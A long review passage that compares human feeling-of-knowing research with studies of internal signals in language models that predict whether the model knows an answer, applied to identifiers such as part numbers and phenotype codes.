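These rates assume that all digits are equally likely, but people and models both favour some digits. The researchers should therefore also compare each wrong answer with the targets of other questions, as Koriat and Lieblich did with words. An answer with one wrong digit often has the first digit right too, so the analysis should allow an answer to count under more than one type.

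Similar percentages in this table would not show that the errors have similar causes, so the experiment also needs changes that should affect only models or only people. Researchers could train two copies of the model that differ only in whether they read digits singly or in groups of three. If the errors move with the group boundaries, tokens are responsible. Researchers could also ask half the human participants to repeat a meaningless syllable aloud while studying the codes, which interferes with silent rehearsal. If that half makes fewer sound-alike errors, sound is responsible. Everyone should see the codes printed without spaces, because spaces could lead people to group the characters too.

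If human and model errors differ only where tokens or sound are involved, research on human partial recall would be a useful guide to the rest of a model's errors. If they differ throughout, even when people and models have learned the codes equally well, the similarity is probably superficial, and predictions about models will have to come from experiments on models. I think a mixed result is most likely, because interference between similar items could arise in almost any memory that stores many things in a limited space, whereas swaps and sound-alikes depend on how people hold a sequence in memory.

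## How people judge whether they know something they cannot recall

An engineer who can't recall a regulator's part number may still have a feeling of knowing, which is the expectation that they could pick the number out of a list. This judgment is part of metamemory, which covers how people monitor their own memory and how they respond, such as by searching longer or giving up.

People who cannot recall something might still detect directly that it is stored in memory, or they might infer this from clues, such as how familiar the question sounds. The difference matters for language models because a model could have similar clues, and any system that relies on them should make errors in the same situations. Psychologists have mostly studied these judgments with general knowledge, word pairs and sums. The closest thing to an identifier in their experiments is a string of four or five random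 consonants.

### Hart's monitor

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, introduced the procedure that most later studies use. People first try to recall the answer to a question. If they fail, they judge whether they would recognise it. Later they take a multiple-choice test, which shows whether that judgment was right. For a question about planets, the options were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984). In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found that the judgments predicted fairly well which answers people would recognise.

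Hart proposed that memory includes a monitor, separate from retrieval, that detects whether an item is in storage. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to the directory of a computer disk, which lists the files so that nobody has to open them to check that they exist. The idea also fits how quickly people can reject some questions. Koriat (1995) gives the example of the phone number of Woody Allen's parents. Most people can say at once that they don't know it, without searching their memory for digits.

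The feeling of knowing also seems to guide how long people search. Nelson, Gerler and Narens found that people with a stronger feeling took longer to give up, but only when they had no answer to offer. When they had guessed wrongly, the relationship disappeared or reversed.

However, accurate judgments don't prove that people have a monitor that detects what is in memory. Someone might expect to recognise the capital of Sweden because they can recall the capital of Denmark, and they would often be right. To tell detection from inference, researchers had to find cases in which such clues were misleading about what was in memory.

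### How familiar the question is

One clue people may use is cue familiarity, which is how familiar the terms of the question are, whether or not they know the answer. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested this with two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, some of which they repeated many times. For each problem, people had 850 milliseconds to decide whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to work it out. This was too little time to retrieve the answer first, and the payment scheme strongly favoured correct retrieval.

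People made these quick decisions well. But when Reder and Ritter varied how often whole problems and their parts appeared, the decisions followed exposure to the parts more closely than knowledge of the answer. The clearest evidence came from problems that kept the numbers of a familiar problem but changed the operation, such as from addition to multiplication. People had never seen the answers to these problems, yet they were as likely to think they knew them as they were for the original problems.

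This resembles being asked for another identifier of a familiar item. A biologist who has read "TP53" hundreds of times might feel that they also know the gene's number, HGNC:11998, because everything in the question is familiar except which number belongs to the gene.

Another possible explanation was that people mistook the changed problem for the original and began to retrieve the old answer, so that the feeling came from retrieving the wrong answer. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested this with problems that 25 people saw often but rarely solved. On five of every seven appearances, the screen went blank as soon as the person had chosen between retrieving and calculating, so the problem became more familiar each time but the person got little practice with the answer. People's choices followed how familiar the problem was, not how retrievable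 any answer was. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which people had become familiar with the problems a day earlier.

Familiarity with a problem is usually a sensible clue that one knows the answer, since people who have seen a problem many times have usually had more chances to learn it. *Knowing we know before we know* (Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber, 2009) repeated the task and found that people chose retrieval more often for problems they had seen more often, and that those retrievals were more accurate. Electrical activity on the scalp differed between successful retrievals and calculations as early as 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared, but not in people who never managed a correct retrieval in time.

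People make the quick decision before they try to recall anything, so it could differ from the feeling that remains after recall fails. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992) studied the later feeling in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, using word pairs in which the first word was the cue and the second the target.

| What people did beforehand | Recall of the target | Feeling of knowing |
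|---|---|---|
| Generated the target themselves instead of reading it | Better | No change |
| Rated the cue for pleasantness | No change | Higher |

If people could detect an unrecalled answer in memory, strengthening that answer should have raised their feeling of knowing it. One of the four experiments, which used general knowledge questions, did find that exposure to the answer raised this feeling. The effect disappeared when Schwartz and Metcalfe corrected problems in the experiment's design.

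### How much comes to mind

Koriat proposed that people use a different clue, accessibility, which is how much information comes to mind when they try to recall something, and how easily. On his account, people can't directly tell whether that information is correct, so someone who thinks of three letters of a name should feel surer of knowing it than someone who thinks of one, even if all three are wrong.

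A 1973 experiment by Blake had seemed to support a link between the feeling of knowing and partial recall. People memorised three-letter strings such as LBN and later had to report three letters, guessing if necessary. They had a positive feeling of knowing 32% of the time when none of the letters was right and 73% of the time when two were right.

As Koriat points out, Blake's method can't show whether people's confidence depended on how much they recalled or on how accurate it was, because they had to report three letters and guess any they couldn't remember. Suppose one person remembers L and B and guesses K. Another remembers L, wrongly remembers D, and also guesses K. Both have two letters in mind, so they should be equally confident if confidence depends only on how much came to mind. But Blake's scoring gives the first person two and the second person one, because it can't distinguish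 the wrongly remembered D from a wrong guess.

Asking for a judgment only after errors also reveals to people that their answer was wrong. If someone names Liechtenstein as the small state between France and Spain, and the experimenter then asks whether they would recognise the right answer, they may be confident because they now know it isn't Liechtenstein and remember considering Andorra.

Koriat's first experiment changed both features. Thirty students at the University of Haifa each memorised 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. Each string appeared for one second, and the student then spent 18 seconds naming the ink colours of printed colour words, which made rehearsal difficult. The student then reported as many letters as possible, in any order. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong letter cancelled all the points for that string, so students had good reason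 to omit letters rather than guess. Whatever they had reported, they then rated from 0 to 100 their chance of recognising the string among eight options.

The options made it hard for someone who remembered only one or two letters to choose correctly. The correct option had all four letters in a new order, another had none of them, and the other six combined one, two or three of them with letters from the option that had none. For FKDR, the correct option was RDFK, and the wrong ones included DBFK and RJKD. The test therefore measured memory for the letters but not for their order, and reproducing an identifier requires both.

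| Letters reported | Mean feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Both columns rise with the number of letters, but at different rates. When people reported one letter, they gave themselves about a 21% chance of recognising the string, but they then recognised more than half of the strings. Only 21 of the 30 students ever reported exactly one letter, so that row is less certain than the last two.

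Koriat separated the amount recalled from its accuracy by comparing groups of trials with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. When there were more wrong letters, the feeling of knowing was higher in 19 of 20 comparisons, and recognition was worse in 15 of 19, with one tie. Some of these comparisons include very few trials. In a second experiment, with 24 students and five-letter strings, the feeling of knowing was again higher with more wrong letters in 20 of 22 comparisons, but recognition was worse in only 14 of 24. The evidence that wrong letters raise the feeling of knowing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they go with worse recognition.

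When the number of correct letters was not held constant, the mean judgment fell from 68.1 with no wrong letters to 39.4 with three, because people who reported wrong letters usually had fewer correct ones.

### Why the judgment still works

People's judgments in the four-letter experiment were useful even though wrong letters inflated them. Koriat measured this with gamma. Take two strings from the same person, one that they later recognised and one that they didn't, and ignore pairs with equal judgments. If $C$ is the number of pairs in which the recognised string had the higher judgment and $D$ the number in which it had the lower one, then

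$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A gamma of 0 is no better than guessing, and a gamma of 1 is perfect. After Koriat divided each person's judgments into high and low, gamma averaged 0.55, so the judgments ordered about 78% of these pairs correctly.

People's judgments of whether they knew the string predicted recognition because 88.8% of the letters they reported were correct. The number of letters that came to mind was therefore nearly a count of correct letters, and people with more correct letters were better at recognising the string. This explanation doesn't require a separate process that monitors memory. The number of reported letters alone predicted recognition about as well as the person's own judgment did (gamma 0.58).

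The condition can hold even for someone who knows very little. Suppose a person says "I know it" whenever any answer comes to mind. If they know 10 answers out of 100 and nothing comes to mind for the other 90, their judgments are perfect. If they know 60 but a wrong answer comes to mind for each of the other 40, they say "I know it" every time, so their judgments don't distinguish the answers they know from those they don't. The accuracy of the judgments depends on the share of correct answers among those that come to mind.

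People's judgments were somewhat sensitive to accuracy. When people reported four letters, their mean judgment was 88.6 if all four were right and 82.0 if some were wrong. Koriat attributes such differences to ease of recall. In the second experiment, people began their answers sooner when the letters were right. For the same number of letters, their mean judgment was 43.1 after fast answers and 38.8 after slow ones. Recognition was also somewhat better after fast answers, but that difference could have been due to chance.

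Accessible information can include a word's meaning as well as fragments of its spelling. In a third experiment, people learned made-up foreign words for Hebrew words and, when they couldn't recall a translation, could say whether it meant something good or bad. Their mean feeling of knowing was 50.1 when they got this right, 47.3 when they got it wrong and 34.9 when they chose not to say. The judgments barely predicted recognition this time. An engineer who remembers that a part "was one of the Texas Instruments ones" might likewise gain confidence from that memory, even if the part came from another manufacturer.

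The most worrying result for identifiers comes from two trials in which a student reported four letters, all wrong, and still gave a high judgment (mean 90.0). In both trials, the letters were the complete previous string in the right order. A model makes a similar error when it gives the seizure code for ataxia, because that code is a complete answer to a different question. Two trials can't show how often this happens, but smaller intrusions were common. In that experiment, 57% of the wrong letters came from the previous string, compared with 25% expected by chance.

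Koriat acknowledges that most of his evidence is correlational. Recalling letters may raise confidence, or confident people may search for longer and so recall more letters. Confident people answered sooner, which favours the first explanation. The students had also seen each string less than half a minute earlier, whereas an engineer may last have seen a part number years ago.

### How the two clues combine

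Familiarity and accessibility are easy to confuse, because a familiar question also tends to bring more to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, argue that both contribute to the feeling of knowing, with familiarity acting first. If a question seems unfamiliar enough, the person says "I don't know" without searching further. Otherwise they search, and whatever they find strengthens the feeling that they know the answer.

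They illustrate this with a case in which people in Israel were asked which US state Yale University is in. Nobody answered correctly, but 42% gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer still expected to recognise the right one 45% of the time, but did so 8% of the time. Another group, asked where the College of William and Mary is, offered no answers and correctly felt that they didn't know. Both questions had the same 50 possible answers, but only the familiar name made people consider them.

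To test the idea more carefully, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote questions in sets of four. One set asked who composed the music for the ballet *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, then asked the same two questions about the much less familiar *The Legend of Joseph*. People can name many more composers than choreographers, so a question about a composer should bring more candidates to mind.

Forty students tried to answer the questions and then rated, from 25% to 100%, their chance of picking the right answer from four. The mean rating was 49.2% for familiar subjects and 33.0% for unfamiliar ones. Large categories also raised the rating, mainly when the subject was familiar. Yet the students picked the right answer only 27.6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The same pattern appeared in eight sets where nobody had recalled any correct answers, so people can't have been detecting answers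 they could almost retrieve.

Whether students had written an answer made a larger difference than either of these. Those who had written one gave a mean rating of 77.5%, while those who had left a blank gave 36.8%. Only a quarter of the written answers were correct.

The two-stage account implies that very quick judgments should depend on familiarity alone, but category size affected judgments that people made in about two seconds. Koriat and Levy-Sadot suggest that reading a question automatically activates some related information before any deliberate search. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

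People's feeling of knowing depends on the question as well as on what they know. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 56 people 62 definitions and found that some definitions reliably made people feel they knew the word but didn't help them much in finding it. According to Koriat and Levy-Sadot, the feeling was too strong for words with many "close neighbours", other words that roughly fit the definition. "An adjustable three-terminal regulator" is such a definition because it fits dozens of parts.

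### Newer evidence on accuracy and confidence

Researchers still disagree about whether correct fragments raise the feeling of knowing more than wrong ones. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, describe earlier results as inconsistent. They asked 26 people to judge their feeling of knowing before asking what they could remember about the answer, the reverse of Koriat's order, so people could not base the judgment on what they had just written down. People with more accurate partial knowledge were better at recognising the answer, as Koriat's account predicts.

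A study of news events shows that familiarity can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In *Ecological validity of don’t remember and don’t know* (2023), younger and older adults rated how familiar each event was.

| Response to the question | Mean familiarity |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.66 |
| Wrong answer | 3.19 |
| "Don't remember" | 3.16 |
| "Don't know" | 1.84 |

Familiarity clearly distinguishes "don't know" responses from all others. It differs much less between correct and wrong answers, and wrong answers were about as familiar as events that people said they had forgotten. A system that used familiarity alone could identify questions about things it had never encountered, but it would miss many errors on other questions.

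A feeling of knowing may also indicate how much to trust a person's later confidence. Pournaghdali, Schwartz and Soto (2025), in *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity*, asked people to name celebrities in one experiment and to answer general knowledge questions in another. When people could not recall an answer, they rated their feeling of knowing, said whether the answer was on the tip of the tongue, took a recognition test and rated their confidence in their choice. Their confidence ratings distinguished right choices from wrong ones more accurately when they had a strong feeling of knowing or felt the answer was on the tip of the tongue.

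Hart found that people with the feeling are more likely to choose correctly, and this study found that they are also better at telling whether they have. This is probably because people who remember something about the answer can check the options against what they remember. If that also holds for part numbers, an engineer who half-remembers "LM317" should judge their own choice from a catalogue better than one who is guessing. The study was not designed to show whether the feeling itself causes the improvement.

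### What this predicts for identifiers

Phenotype codes would be close to a worst case for a model that judged its knowledge by cue familiarity. Biomedical papers often mention the terms but rarely give their codes, so "tremor" is like "Yale" in the Israeli experiment, a familiar name with no link to the answer. Do and colleagues found that a term's popularity barely predicted whether GPT-4 got its code right, so confidence based on the term's familiarity would barely predict accuracy either.

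Well-known families of parts should produce the same false confidence. A model's training data may mention the LM317 many times but include a particular order number for it only once. Researchers could test this with the *Swan Lake* design by choosing well-known and obscure chips from large and small families, keeping only the questions that the model always gets wrong, and comparing its confidence across the four groups. Any difference would have to come from something other than knowledge of the answer.

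Related but wrong information should also raise confidence. In a 1985 experiment by Brown and Bradley, people who had just seen the names of other cities in a US state felt surer that they would recognise its capital. A similar test for a model would use a prompt that mentions several related regulators but not the right one. If the model's confidence rises but its accuracy doesn't, its confidence probably depends on the amount of related information.

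A person's feeling of knowing works well when most of what comes to mind is correct, and models often fail this condition. Koriat's students got 88.8% of the letters they chose to report right. GPT-4o, whose prompt required a code for every phenotype term, got 8.8% of the codes right. The main obstacle is that the model always produces an answer. A person who knew only 8.8% of the codes but drew a blank on the rest would still have an excellent feeling of knowing.

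A model that always completes the string is like Blake's participants, who had to report three letters however much they remembered. Its codes are always full length, so their length can't show how much it recalled. Letting it mark unknown digits could restore this clue. People also felt surer once they had written down an answer, and a model that judges its own finished code has always written one already.

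The remaining factor is ease. A model doesn't hesitate before a doubtful digit as a person might, so the closest equivalent is probably how strongly it favours one token over the alternatives. But the fixed parts of an identifier are easy to produce for anyone who knows the format. In the invented LM317 example, the four tokens had an average probability of 87%, but the chance of producing the whole string was only 52%. A useful measure of ease would have to focus on the characters that distinguish one item from another.

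Some errors would not show in either the amount recalled or the ease of recalling it. Koriat's two students recalled the previous string completely and were very confident, and a model that retrieves the whole of a neighbouring part's number might produce every token with high probability. Detecting such an error would take some sign that the number doesn't belong with the question.

Even if people have no monitor of the kind Hart proposed, a model might. Psychologists had to infer what people's judgments draw on, but researchers can read a model's hidden states directly and train a probe to predict errors from them. Koriat's comparison with a simple letter count suggests testing such a probe against a simple baseline. For phenotype codes, a baseline that uses exposure counts and other facts about the term and its code ranks a term the model gets right above one it gets wrong 94% to 95% of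 the time. A probe that does no better may be detecting little more than how common the term and its code are.

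## Signals inside a model before it starts to answer

Before a model writes the first word of its answer, it computes a hidden state at every layer for every token in the question. Researchers have found information in these hidden states about whether the answer will be right. A signal read at this point resembles the quick judgments in Reder and Ritter's experiments, where people had to say whether they could retrieve an answer before they had time to do so. Software could also use the signal as a warning to look up an identifier, such as a part number, instead of letting the model make one up.

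Studies usually score a signal by its AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a random question the model gets right above a random one it gets wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The exposure counts and other facts that predict which phenotype codes a model knows score 0.94 to 0.95. The studies of internal signals used trivia, films, people and similar subjects, and none tested identifiers.

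### Early probes

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a model with 52 billion parameters a second output called P(IK), for "probability that I know". To get training labels, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. They then trained the whole model, including the new output, to predict these labels from the question. On new trivia questions, the P(IK) predictions had an AUROC of 0.864.

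The signal did not transfer reliably to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Training on several tasks, including LAMBADA, raised the LAMBADA score to 0.853. A signal trained on trivia might therefore do poorly on part numbers unless its training also includes them.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a simple probe to predict, from a subject's name alone, what share of questions about that subject a model would answer correctly. They put the name into a neutral sentence ("This document describes Napoleon") and gave the probe the average of the hidden states at the name's last token from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. On subjects outside the probe's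 training data, its predictions correlated with the true share at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. The number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page correlated with the true share at only 0.25 to 0.32.

That comparison probably understates how well popularity predicts accuracy, because it uses a correlation with raw page views, which are very uneven. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of page views instead, the probe still did better in most cases, but the two were almost level for the accuracy of one model's biographies (0.66 and 0.65). Stronger evidence comes from training LLaMA 2 further on the Wikipedia articles about certain subjects. The probe's scores for those subjects rose, while the scores for others tended to fall. The training changed the information stored in the model but not the subjects' popularity, so the probe must be measuring more than popularity.

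However, the probe gives one score per subject, which is a serious limitation for identifiers. Suppose a model gets 90% of general questions about well-known chips right but only 10% of questions about their order numbers, and four in five questions are general. Its average accuracy is then

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$$

A perfect subject-level probe would give each of these chips a score of 74%, which is far too high for questions about order numbers.

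Models can also learn how much they know about a subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the diaries of invented people, with one to eight entries per person, and then asked for all of one person's entries. Small models typically recalled a random number of entries, while models with enough parameters and training data recalled the right number. These larger models may not have known the total in advance, since a model could also succeed by working out after each entry whether another exists. Even if a model knows that it has five facts about a chip, it may not know whether the chip's order number is one of them.

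### Features that respond to known names

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information without showing whether the model uses it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for parts of the hidden state that affect what the model does. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large set. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as sport or uncertainty.

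The researchers asked Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. They compared which features were active on the last token of the name. Some features were active almost only for known items and others almost only for unknown ones, and the best of them worked for all four kinds of item. In the model with 2 billion parameters, the separation was clearest from about layer 9, in the middle of the model.

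The "unknown" feature could respond to very small changes in a name. It was active for "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men", while the "known" feature was active for the correct names. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often a single wrong character has this effect. If part numbers worked the same way, a non-existent number such as LM3177 might activate the "unknown" feature, but LM337, which is also a familiar name, would not.

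To test whether the features affect the model's answers, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the chat version of the model processed a question. Adding the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly every question. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals about unknown items. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it turned a refusal about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, into a confident date of birth. The changes were large, around twice the normal size of the hidden state, and had weaker effects in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

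The features also affect recall. In these models, components called attention heads copy facts from the position of the name to the position where the answer will begin. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for a famous name, and adding the "known" feature increased it. So recognising a name seems to make the model more likely both to answer and to use what it has stored about that name.

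The facts a model has stored may still be wrong. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, an informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the experiment to other languages. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the recognition features still affected that wrong answer. This is consistent with the features responding to the name rather than to the accuracy of the fact.

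### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how recognition leads to an answer or a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The main steps are as follows:

1. Any question from a user activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. If the name in the question is unfamiliar, "unknown name" features add to that push.
3. If the name is familiar, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features.
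4. With the apology suppressed, the model gives whichever answer its other features favour most.

The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replied with an apology and a statement that it had no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random.

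This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the requested detail is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. When asked for a paper by a less famous researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had partly activated the features for known answers, and when the experimenters suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer the Karpathy question too.

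The invented answer was a real title attached to the wrong person, much as a model may give the real part number LM337 for the wrong regulator. A question about the LM317's order number could fail in the same way. The name "LM317" would suppress the apology, and the model would assemble the most plausible string it could, perhaps LM317KCSG3, but nobody has traced this for a part number.

The account is also incomplete. It rests on a few individual questions, and the researchers often had to change features by much more than their normal range to see an effect. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so something else must also affect whether it answers.

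### Cue familiarity in a model

The Karpathy example closely resembles the Israeli experiment in which the familiar name "Yale" led people to guess a state. The mechanism also fits the first stage of Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account, in which, if a question seems unfamiliar enough, people say "I don't know" without searching.

But the evidence for cue familiarity in people came from experiments that separated familiarity with the question from knowledge of the answer. Reder and Ritter did this by changing the operation in a familiar arithmetic problem. Ferrando and colleagues' method doesn't separate the two, because they counted a name as known only if the model could supply facts about it. Their "known" feature could therefore be responding to familiarity with the name or to knowledge of those facts.

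Researchers could test whether the "known" feature tracks cue familiarity by training a model on texts about invented chips. One group of chips would each appear hundreds of times but almost never with their order numbers, while a second group would each appear only 20 times, always with their order numbers. The feature would be tracking cue familiarity if it were more active for the first group even though the model gave more correct order numbers for the second.

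### Asking the model whether it can answer

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, borrowed the human term for a score based on a direct question. They showed the model a question $q$, asked "Can you answer this question correctly?", and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$J(q) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid q)}{P(\text{yes} \mid q) + P(\text{no} \mid q)}$$

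If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, with the rest spread over other tokens, then $J$ is 0.75. Any score above 0.5 counts as a judgment that the model can answer.

To find where this judgment forms, Fu and colleagues corrupted the subject's name in the input, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time. Restoration had the most effect about two-thirds of the way through the model or slightly later, at layers 20 and 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Earlier work on other models had placed fact recall about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues take this gap to suggest that the judgment is a separate step from recall. The gap may also arise partly because a model's last layers prepare any output, including a "yes" or a "no". The peak stayed in the same place when the replies were "1" and "2" or "A" and "B", so it doesn't depend on the words "yes" and "no".

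In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues examined what happens to the score when a model learns new facts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Model | Trained questions right | New questions right | AUROC on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.0% | 67.2% | 0.688 |
| After ordinary training on the facts | 87.4% | 54.6% | 0.519 |
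| After Fu and colleagues' method | 96.1% | 69.2% | 0.809 |

Ordinary training taught the model many of the new facts, but the model got more of the other questions wrong, and its score became nearly useless for telling which ones it got wrong. How much the score worsened is uncertain. In three repeat runs with slightly different settings, accuracy on new questions was again low, at about 52%, but the score's AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.64.

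Their method has three steps. First, they sample the model's answers and train it only on the part that needs correcting. Next, they train a separate set of weights to predict whether the model will be right, using several saved versions of the model from the first step so that the predictions keep up as the facts change. Finally, they reward the model for judging correctly and then either answering or explaining why it can't. This last step raised the AUROC from 0.770 to 0.809, but the model writes a little reasoning before it judges, so the higher figure is probably not based on the question alone.

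The model originally judged that it could answer 68.3% of the new questions it got wrong. The full method reduced this to 43.2%, but the share of correctly answered questions that the model judged it couldn't answer rose from 12.2% to 18.4%. Across the 1,000 questions, false "can answer" judgments fell from about 224 to 133, while false "can't answer" judgments rose from about 82 to 127. This is a good tradeoff for identifiers if a wrong part number does much more harm than an unnecessary lookup.

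The method seems to help mainly by protecting the judgment during an update. An existing technique, EliCal, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the model without any new facts, although the model's accuracy with it was only 62.2%. Results also vary by model. In two LLaMA 2 models, the AUROC stayed at 0.500 even after Fu and colleagues trained the judgment directly.

A signal can become outdated when the model is updated, and AUROC only partly shows this. Fu and colleagues updated a model three times, keeping the judgment weights from the first round. The AUROC fell only from 0.798 to 0.754, but the rate of false "can answer" judgments rose from 45.5% to 75.2%. The score still ranked questions fairly well, but the cut-off of 0.5 no longer worked. A company that trains a model on its parts catalogue should recheck any such cut-off afterwards.

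### Effects of misleading context

Fu and colleagues also tested whether their trained score is affected by the clues that mislead people. They selected 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. The score was higher when the model kept giving the same wrong answer, whereas a score that reflected only whether the model knew the answer should have been low throughout. The mean was 0.413 for questions where the most common wrong answer made up no more than about a fifth of the attempts, and 0.808 for the 31 questions where it made up more than about four-fifths. The overall correlation was weak (0.24), but its direction matches Koriat's finding that wrong letters raise the feeling of knowing.

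In another test, they put short pieces of text before 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the answer.

| Text before the question | Mean score | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

Incorrect but related sentences produced the highest scores and the lowest accuracy. Brown and Bradley found a similar result when they tested people on state capitals. If the effect carries over to electronics, including a sister part's datasheet in the prompt could make a model more confident about a part number it hasn't learned.

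Unrelated words had a larger effect than any of the related text, cutting the mean score by more than two-thirds even though accuracy rose slightly. A fixed cut-off on this score would therefore produce many false warnings whenever the prompt contains irrelevant material.

These results don't show that models form the judgment as people do. Fu and colleagues trained the score to predict correct answers, and they state that their work does not validate Koriat's process in models. They also tested only the trained version, so they can't tell whether the original model was already sensitive to the same clues or became sensitive through training.

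### Difficulty, popularity or self-knowledge

A signal can predict a model's errors without measuring what that model knows. Questions about obscure subjects are hard for every model, so a probe that detects obscure subjects will predict errors well for any model.

Even a simple measure of agreement between what a model says it knows and what it gets right can be misleading. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies matched its actual performance 90.71% of the time, but it got 92.68% of the questions right, so replying "yes" every time would have matched more often. Replying "yes" every time would also have matched more often for the other two commercial models in the study, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of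 the three is current any more.

Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" when its answer is right, the false alarm rate is how often it says "yes" when its answer is wrong, and $z$ converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. A model that says "yes" equally often in both cases scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Under the usual assumptions, these scores correspond to AUROCs of about 0.75, 0.75 and 0.68. The replies carried some information about individual questions, but much less than the raw agreement suggests.

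To rule out cue familiarity, Park and colleagues taught a small model facts about fictional events, using half of the questions in a published set. Its accuracy on the set rose from 1.45% to 51.64%, but $d'$ was only 0.20. After they trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia, $d'$ for the fictional events rose to 0.65. They conclude that the model had learned to refer to its internal state.

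The experiment rules out familiarity from the model's original training. But the accuracy of about 50% suggests that the test mixed questions the model had just studied with ones it hadn't. If so, the questions whose answers it knew were also the ones it had seen, and it could have judged just as well by whether the question was familiar. Schunn and colleagues avoided this confound in people by showing them some problems many times while giving them little practice with the answers. The same control would be easy to add for a model.

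Whether models have special access to their own states is a separate dispute. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 open models' statements about sentences with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. If a model could introspect, its statements should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. The tests concerned grammar and the choice of the next word, so they don't settle whether models can report on their knowledge of facts. Hidden states can also contain information that a model doesn't report.

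Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question two kinds of evidence that language models can introspect. The first comes from tests in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained on the input alone did at least as well as the models. The second comes from tests in which models had to detect whether someone had tampered with their hidden states. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as tampering, so they may have been responding to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not establish that language models monitor their own states.

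Other researchers read the evidence more favourably. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) cite studies on both sides and find no agreed definition of what a model would have to do to show metacognition. The disagreement is partly about that definition. Singh and colleagues require a model to represent its own states as such, whereas Fu and colleagues use "feeling of knowing" only for a judgment about whether the model can answer.

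A system that flags doubtful identifiers could work without introspection in either sense, as long as its signal predicts errors better than facts anyone can look up. Song and colleagues' comparison suggests a way to check whether the signal adds anything to those facts. Researchers could train two copies of a model on different halves of a list of codes, with equally common terms in each half. A signal from the first copy reflects the difficulty of the question if it predicts both copies' errors equally well, but if it predicts the first copy's errors much better, it reflects something about what that copy learned.

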